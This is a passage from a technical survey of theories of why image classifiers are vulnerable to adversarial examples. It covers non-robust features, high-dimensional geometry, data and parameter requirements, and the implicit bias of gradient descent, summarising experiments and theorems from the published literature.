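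Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested instead that the labels pass on what the original network has learned. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly, without perturbing them. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the real test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier assigned digits to pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained on these pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits. Wallace describes both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

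In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the original researchers (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues) accept that distillation occurs but say that it passes features from one network to the other. For example, if a network calls a horse on a green background a frog, a new network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true. Imitating a network that relied on useless features would produce a useless network. The fixed rule also limits Wallace's objection. The rule sets each label from the original class alone, so information about the original network can reach the new one only through the perturbations.

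### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using patterns that predict the label. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different starting weights and looked for perturbations that reduce

L(attacked network, x + η, target class) + average of L(other networks, x + η, true class)

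where L is the loss. The perturbation has to fool the attacked network while the other ten still give the right answer. At a max norm of 8/255, this succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But the perturbed images led a newly trained network to the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. The table shows how often the new network gave the true label and how often it gave the shifted one.

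| Perturbations in the training images | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, max norm | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, 2-norm | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, 2-norm | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to give the visible objects their shifted labels and learned almost nothing about the true labels. Attacks on ordinary networks can therefore exploit accidental flaws, or "bugs", as well as predictive patterns. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that their claim was that the fragile features would remain even if every bug were fixed. They also used Nakkiran's result against Wallace, because the attacked network assigns Nakkiran's images to their shifted labels just as it does with PGD images, but a new network can't learn the classes from Nakkiran's images.

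The table also shows a weakness in the original argument. In the max-norm tests, even when the new network was trained on ordinary PGD images, its predictions matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, although its 23.7% accuracy on the true labels is still much better than guessing. The preference for fragile patterns over visible objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured therefore depends on the type of attack.

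In another experiment, Nakkiran created images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and mislabelled 10% of them. On a scale where the two colours are −1 and +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to fool it on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels made it fragile, so overfitting can cause adversarial examples even when the data contain no obvious fragile pattern.

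Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every dataset has such features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad. It would count the sum of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one as non-robust and useful, even though only the useless part can be attacked. They reply that such mixtures could not have produced the fixed-rule result. The perturbations would have reversed only the useless part, so the new network would have learned to connect the useful part with the wrong class. The experiments therefore support a narrower idea of non-robust features than the formal definition covers.

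The fixed-rule experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. Nakkiran notes that an attacker could make the network systematically confuse classes, for example by calling cats birds, by imperceptibly perturbing every training image while keeping the correct labels.

### A training set without the fragile features

If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this using an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until the two images produced similar activations in the network's last hidden layer. They gave the changed image the original's label. It should then contain the features that the adversarially trained network uses, while any other features come from the random image and don't help predict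 the label. As a control, they made a "non-robust" dataset in the same way with an ordinary network.

| Training | Unaltered images | 2-norm 0.25 | 2-norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

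Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller limit. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard part of training, such as batch normalisation or gradient descent, can fully explain adversarial vulnerability, since the same process produced a much more robust network from different data. But that network was still far less robust than one produced by adversarial training, so the experiment does not show that the data are the only cause.

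Later tests confirmed the gain for small perturbations but not for the larger ones usually tested. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack and measured robust accuracy of 18.93% at a 2-norm of 0.5, close to the original result, and 12.37% at a max norm of 4/255. Without the usual random flips and crops during training, the 2-norm result dropped to 8.24%. Crawford and colleagues found robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where their adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

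### Usefulness under other training methods

Li and colleagues also question whether the fragile patterns should be called useful. Both networks in the relabelling experiment learned to predict labels through supervised training, and a pattern could help with that task but be worthless for anything else. Li and colleagues therefore trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then used a simple linear classifier to predict the class from what each network had learned.

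The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* as a share of the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images.

| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 |

Robust features worked well with every method, but non-robust features lost roughly half or more of their usefulness without supervised training. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet collection, they kept less than 15% of it with each of the three other methods. The reverse test gave a similar result. Non-robust features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy when another contrastive network learned from them, but only 18.71% with supervised training. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts for one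 kind of training and do not capture what the images show.

This limits the claim that fragile features are as real as ears or tails, but it does not refute the explanation of adversarial examples. The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues requires only that the patterns predict labels on new images, and the supervised result of 0.914 confirms that they do. The comparison also puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. A network that learns to fill in missing patches of a picture gains most from large visible shapes, and in the non-robust dataset those shapes come from a random image unrelated to the label. Low scores may therefore mean that a method ignores the patterns, even though they predict the class.

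### Telling features from bugs

Since both kinds of adversarial example exist, Crawford and colleagues measured how common each is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. For each adversarial example, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the average outputs for the original and altered images. They divided this distance by the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' average output differs as much between the two images as between, say, a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means that the change affects only the attacked network, which makes the example a bug.

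To check the score, they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial examples whose perturbations had a max norm of 16/255. The network still gave ordinary PGD examples the same wrong label 95.1% of the time. For examples made with Nakkiran's method, it gave the same wrong label only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label for 85.7%. Bugs therefore depend on the exact pixels much more than ordinary PGD examples do.

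The next table shows the share of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that favours network weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Attack limit (max norm) | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
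| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, most successful one-level attacks are bugs, but almost none of those at the usual limit of 8/255 are. Bugs still exist at that size, since Nakkiran could produce them for 98.6% of images. But PGD follows the steepest gradient, which, given enough room, leads mainly to patterns that the copies also use. The measured share of bugs therefore depends on the attack as well as the network.

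SAM reduces the share of bugs at small sizes but does not make the features more robust. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changes the features enough to fool the network. It averaged about 3.3 storage levels with both SAM and ordinary training, compared with 13 after adversarial training. This suggests that bugs and fragile features are separate weaknesses, because a training method can reduce one without affecting the other.

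The score is based on the assumption that a perturbation affecting all the copies changes a pattern that predicts the label. Networks of the same design could share a flaw that predicts nothing, and the score would count an example as feature-based even if it exploited such a flaw. The relabelling experiments make this unlikely as a general explanation, but they can't rule it out for any single image. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds of example.

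They also used the score to find out why networks trained on the robust dataset remain so vulnerable. If the dataset had removed the fragile features and left only bugs, most successful attacks should have been bugs. At 8/255, only 9.6% of them scored below 0.10, so the network had learned fragile features again. When Crawford and colleagues used this network to build another dataset by the same method, its images looked much more like those in the non-robust dataset than those in the robust one. They argue that a robust feature can consist of many useful fragile ones, and that a new network can learn some of these without learning the robust feature they form together. If so, editing the images cannot fully remove fragile features, because whether a pattern is fragile also depends on how the network computes it.

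## High-dimensional geometry as the cause

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. With enough dimensions, almost every point can lie close to any region of moderate size, a property called concentration of measure. If images behave this way and a classifier mislabels only 1% of them, nearly every image lies close to a mislabelled one, whatever features the classifier relies on. Theorems show that some idealised data behave this way, but measurements on real image collections suggest that the effect there is small.

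### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

The simplest example is the surface of a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator, far from most other points. In n dimensions, the height of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With n = 500, the standard deviation is 0.045, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10, and a typical point is only about 0.1 away from it.

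A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all regions covering the same share of the sphere, a cap is furthest from the other points. If the 1% consists of many scattered patches, a typical point is even closer to one of them.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, including Goodfellow, tested this idea on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on. A classifier that measured the point's distance from the centre would never make a mistake.

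They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves a point only along its own sphere, so the correct answer never changes and every adversarial example lies on the data manifold. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the task with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

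They also proved a limit that applies to every classifier. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10. To double it, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance of 0.23, so the measured 0.18 is not surprisingly small. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the average distances were close to the limit for each network's error rate. The networks' errors were therefore in almost the least harmful arrangement possible.

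The theorem does not explain why any errors remain. One of the three designs squares its inputs, so its decision boundary is a stretched sphere with 500 axes. Gilmer and colleagues could therefore check each axis separately. After training on a million points, the boundary was wrong along most axes, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. For a typical point, the deviations along different axes cancel out, but an attacker can move the point along the worst ones. With unlimited training data, the same design learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier for this task that needs only a modest amount of data because it uses the distances between points. The geometry of the spheres therefore makes a classifier fragile only if the classifier already makes some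 errors.

### A theorem about every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that doesn't require any errors on unaltered images. They assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, so images lie in an n-dimensional cube, and that the classifier labels every point in it. They consider a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube's volume, and assume that the class's probability density never exceeds some number U. U would be 1 if the class's images were uniform static, and it grows as the images cluster more tightly.

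Under these assumptions, a random image from the class is either misclassified or within a 2-norm of ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Shafahi and colleagues print 2π in the exponent, but π follows from their own lemma. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) also gives π.

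For uniform static, a perturbation with a 2-norm of 1 is enough to change the label of at least 99.3% of images. On an image of ImageNet size, that is about 0.7 of a storage level per value. But if a class uses only half of each pixel's range, its density is at least 2ⁿ, where n is the number of values in the image. For images of CIFAR-10 size, the theorem then gives no guarantee for perturbations with a 2-norm below about 26, or 120 storage levels per value. Photographs are far more restricted than that. The theorem also counts any change of label as an adversarial example, even if the altered image belongs to the new class.

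The guarantee is weaker still for the max norm. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative probability even for uniform static, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that some regions of the cube do expand this slowly under the max norm, so the proof is not the only reason the guarantee is weak. They also note that a classifier could avoid the theorem by labeling most of the cube "don't know", although an attacker could then push images into that region.

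Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels to separate the effect of dimension from that of image complexity. Both datasets have ten classes and a little over 3,000 input values. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that complexity matters more than dimension, because complex images are less tightly clustered and so have a smaller U, the maximum density of a class. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed, since the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the chosen norm.

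### Natural images do not fill the space

The main objection is that natural images don't spread out as these theorems require. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so natural images occupy only a small part of the cube. As resolution increases, the correlation grows and the distribution becomes more peaked. They conclude that researchers should look for the fault in the classifiers rather than the images.

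Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues confirmed the premise by measuring the same photographs at several resolutions. They found that the region each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. Such concentration doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, but it makes U grow exponentially, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues no longer guarantees anything about small perturbations. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, this geometry is probably not a full explanation.

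To measure how strongly real data concentrate, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of handwritten digits and lies at an average 2-norm distance of 6.59 from the digits. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of only 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry requires.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method of searching for a region that contains at least a chosen share of the images, such as 5%, and has as few other images as possible within a distance of ε. If a classifier made all its errors in this region, an attacker could cause an error only on images in the region or within ε of it. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they found a region that contained 14.22% of the test images, and 29.21% were either in the region or within ε of it. The network from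 Mądry and colleagues has a similar error rate on clean images, 12.70%, but was wrong on 52.96% under attack.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better regions by cutting the space with a single flat surface. On artificial bell-curve data, their method gave 84.18%, compared with the correct theoretical answer of 84.13%. The table shows how many test images lie in or near the best region found by each method. The regions themselves contain about 1% of the images for MNIST and 5 to 6% for the other datasets.

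| Images and attack limit (max norm) | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

At the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, concentration would therefore allow a classifier that misclassifies about 5% of clean images to misclassify only about 6% under attack. The best network on RobustBench misclassifies about 6% of clean images and 26% under attack. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of vulnerability on these datasets.

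This is strong evidence against concentration as the main cause, but it doesn't show that anyone can train such a robust classifier. The method finds a region where errors would do little harm, but a network may be unable to learn to err only there. The search also ignores the images' labels, so the region can contain images that any reasonable classifier gets right. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for working out the real limit on robustness.

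### Errors around a single image

Concentration does apply to random noise. Adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel in many copies of one photograph spreads the copies out in all directions, as the theorems require. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used such copies in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) to predict how close the nearest adversarial example should be.

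For a linear classifier, the prediction is exact. If noise with standard deviation σ makes it misclassify a share μ of the copies, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 away from the original, which is 24 times as far. Even a low error rate on very noisy images therefore implies an adversarial example very close to the clean image.

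Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the linear prediction. In one example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.25. PGD found one at 0.19, while a typical noisy copy was 31 away from the original. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

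The isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result without assuming a linear classifier, but only for the noisy copies. At least half of them must lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. The networks were close to this limit, so geometry explains why errors are so close to noisy images once some errors exist. The prediction for the clean photograph still assumes a nearly flat boundary, as does the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST is an exception. It resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better on noisy images, and Ford and colleagues attribute this to its boundary being far from flat.

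Their work also links robustness to noise with robustness to attacks in practice. Adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images, and training on noisy images moderately improved robustness to attacks. Several defences that relied on gradient masking gave no improvement on noisy images, so noise is a simple test for false robustness. But training on noise did not remove the errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same kind of noise. It remains unexplained why networks make these errors at all.

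### The images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues apply the geometric argument to the network's own classes. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. They hypothesize that this set extends in so many directions that every image is close to it, including photographs of dogs and aeroplanes. If so, the important quantity is the number of directions in which the set extends, which training can change, rather than the number of pixels or the complexity of the photographs.

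To sample the set, they start from uniform random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient ascent until the network is more than 90% confident. They then measure the samples' variance along each principal direction, written λ, and compute the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of input values. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten directions has ten times as much variance as each of the other nine, the ratio drops to about 3.3.

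| Set of images for one class | Input values | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, also gave much higher values for the networks than for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They also found it in CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions. The images that CLIP matched to a string of random letters had as high a participation ratio as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

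Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and gradient ascent had to move the starting noise further to reach them. Most samples look like noise to a person, but in the most robust networks, some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios look like a horse, a dog or a deer.

The relationship is weak in some cases. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% still had ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore become much more robust while some of its classes still extend in almost every direction.

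### Testing the dimension argument

A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because adversarial training could make a network robust and reduce the dimension as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of these networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. A better test would train networks to lower it without using adversarial examples and see whether robust accuracy rises.

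The sampling method raises further doubts, though these are inferred from the published procedure, not from a separate experiment. Given enough samples, uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to classify noise confidently as a cat, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which replace more of the noise with structure. The ratio may therefore largely measure how far gradient ascent had to move the image, in which case it would fall as robustness rises even if dimension had no causal role.

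The starting point matters for the same reason. If sampling began with photographs of cats, an ordinary network would already be confident about most of them, so gradient ascent would stop at once and the ratio would be close to that of the photographs.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets images found by optimisation against photographs from a dataset. People also recognise cats in noisy images, which the photographs don't include. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images that people call cats probably has the full 3,072 dimensions, since people can still recognise a clear cat after a slight change to any pixel. The same is true of every network in the comparison, including the most robust.

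However, noise in the photographs wouldn't close the gap in the participation ratio. Suppose the photographs vary equally in ten directions, and we add noise with a quarter as much total variance, spread evenly over all 3,072 directions. The ratio rises only from 10 to about 16. Even if the noise has as much total variance as the photographs, the ratio is only about 40. The noise objection therefore weakens the claim about exponential differences in volume more than it weakens the measured difference in the ratio.

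Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which each perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. By comparison, a perturbation of 8/255 on every value has a squared 2-norm of only about 3. Higher dimension brings a class closer in this model, but it doesn't explain distances as small as those in real attacks.

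The experiments do show that almost any image of random noise has another image very close to it that an ordinary network classifies as a cat with high confidence, though a person would see only noise. But this is close to a description of adversarial vulnerability, and it doesn't explain why training produces such a network.

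## Too little data, too small a network, or the habits of gradient descent

People still recognise most attacked photographs, which suggests that robust classifiers exist. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list three reasons why training might not find one: it may need too many examples, it may need too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Later work adds that the network may be too small, and that gradient descent, the usual training method, may lead to a fragile solution even when a robust one is available. These causes need different remedies, since more photographs would make up for a shortage of data but would not change which solution gradient descent reaches.

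### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + noise

The pattern θ is fixed but unknown to the learner, and the noise in each entry is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has size 1. σ can be much larger, up to a constant times the fourth root of d.

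A learner with one labelled image can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose the image has d = 150,528 entries, as an ImageNet photograph does, the noise has standard deviation σ = 10, and every entry of the pattern θ is +1 or −1. In any single entry, the noise is usually much larger than the pattern. But when the classifier takes the weighted sum of all the entries of a new image, the pattern contributes about 150,000 and the random variation has a standard deviation of only about 39,000, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

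An attacker can exploit the noise in those weights. The most the attacker can subtract from the total is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 1.2 million here, eight times the sum for θ. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can subtract about 300,000 from a total of 150,000, so accuracy drops almost to zero. If the weights were exactly θ, the same attack would remove only a quarter of the total. Averaging ten labelled images instead of using one reduces the noise enough to bring accuracy under attack back above 99.9%.

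Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with σ at its upper limit, the number of examples needed for robustness lies between

c · ε²√d / log d and c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm. With few examples, the learner's best estimate of each entry of θ is close to zero, because noise could account for most of the evidence. An attacker can subtract this whole estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. The examples then contain no information that separates the two classes, and any classifier is wrong about half the time.

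The gap disappears for some kinds of data. Schmidt and colleagues also considered pixels that are either −1 or +1 and match the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to −1 or +1 needs only one example, because no perturbation below 1 can change a pixel's sign. Adding a similar thresholding layer to real networks greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast when they rounded pixels to two levels.

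An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network learned to classify its training images correctly under attack, but managed only 47% of the test images. It classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so it had mainly failed to generalise its robustness. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. These results are good evidence that a shortage of data limits adversarial training. A shortage of data is a weaker explanation for the vulnerability of ordinarily trained networks, since Stutz and colleagues found that extra images barely helped them against ordinary attacks.

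The shortage of data also has a theoretical limit. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn show that if a set of N classifiers includes a robust one for every task the learner might face, a learner with unlimited computing time can find a suitable one from about log N examples. For the bell-curve model this gives about d examples, which is more than one but not an enormous number.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Both need examples in proportion to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is about d, so the worst case already requires about d examples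 for ordinary accuracy. The bell-curve task is much easier, so it can require one example for ordinary accuracy and about √d for robust accuracy without exceeding the worst-case bound.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by voting. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also uses voting, and notes that the best previous guarantee grew exponentially with the VC dimension. Voting matters because, for some families of classifiers, no method that must choose a single member can learn robustly. In its exact form, Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains a classifier on every subset of the training set, which is impossible for more than a few dozen images.

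### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of 2-norm distance between inputs. If this constant is 2, an attacker needs a perturbation with a 2-norm of at least 0.5 to move the output from +1 to 0. They proved that a network with p parameters that fits n examples in d dimensions closely enough has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

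(δ/s) · √(nd/p)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here s² is the noise in the labels, meaning the squared error that even a perfect predictor could not avoid, and δ is the amount by which the network's training error falls below s². If δ and s are fixed, a Lipschitz constant around 1 requires about nd parameters. About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but the constant is then at least around √d.

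The proof starts with one fixed function that has Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, the outputs of such a function concentrate around their average, so it can't output both −1 and +1 often. At least one of these outputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If n random labels include many of each, the chance that the function fits all of them is about exp(−nd/L²). Among N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A network with p parameters can produce roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so it has a realistic chance of fitting the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

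The theorem has three assumptions. The network's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, none of which may be enormous. The data must have the concentration property, or be a mixture of groups that each have it. The labels must contain noise, and the network must fit them more closely than a perfect predictor could, given that noise. Without noise, a small and smooth function might predict every label.

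Bubeck and Sellke compare the theorem with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and call the comparison "highly speculative". MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. But the digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and an effective dimension between 15 and 150 lowers the estimate to roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The classical rule of one parameter per example gives 60,000, which is closer than the new estimate to the size at which accuracy jumped. But it is 50 times too low for 95% accuracy, which falls within the range of the new estimate. For ImageNet, a similar calculation gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

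The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns training error and the 2-norm, while the experiments measured test accuracy under max-norm attacks. The effective dimension is also uncertain by a factor of ten, so a rough match is easy to find.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives versions for data without the concentration property. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) shows that robust classifiers, whose outputs jump from one class to another, also need on the order of nd parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the limit is necessary with three layers by constructing networks with enormous weights that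 violate the bound.

### What gradient descent selects

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that training can lead to a fragile network, whatever its width, even when a robust network exists for the same data. Their result applies to trained networks, unlike the theorems about networks with random weights.

The data form k clusters, each labelled +1 or −1. The cluster centres have length √d and point in nearly perpendicular directions, so images from different clusters are far apart. A robust two-layer network can have one ReLU unit for each cluster, which outputs zero for images from the other clusters. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, an attacker needs a perturbation of length about 50 to reduce the active unit's output to zero at a cluster centre.

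A linear classifier can also solve this task, using the sum of the positive clusters' centres minus the sum of the negative clusters' centres as its weights. But it responds to all 100 directions at once, so an attacker can make a small change along each one and the effects add up. A perturbation of length 10 is then enough to change its answer. Frei and colleagues showed that training produces ReLU networks with the same weakness. A perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) changes their answer for almost every image, whereas the robust network withstands lengths proportional to √d.

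The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once it has fitted the training data, gradient flow moves towards networks that meet the conditions for the smallest sum of squared weights at a given margin. By a rough count, if a class has 50 clusters, one unit that responds to all of them achieves the same margin with about a seventh of the total squared weight that 50 separate units need. This may be why the preference for small weights favours fragile networks. The same preference lets the network classify new images correctly even if it has far more parameters than training examples.

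When the clusters in this setting are tight, a program that gives each new image the label of the nearest training image is accurate, and fooling it takes a perturbation proportional to √d. The program uses the same training examples, so neither data nor computation is the obstacle. This comparison separates the training method from the other causes more cleanly than any experiment on photographs could.

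Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent, starting from small random weights, makes the weights of every positive unit converge to a multiple of the average of the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative units. They call this feature averaging. The proof covers ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, but it requires the number of dimensions, d, to be at least of the order of k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion times a constant. In a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, the network still learned the averages.

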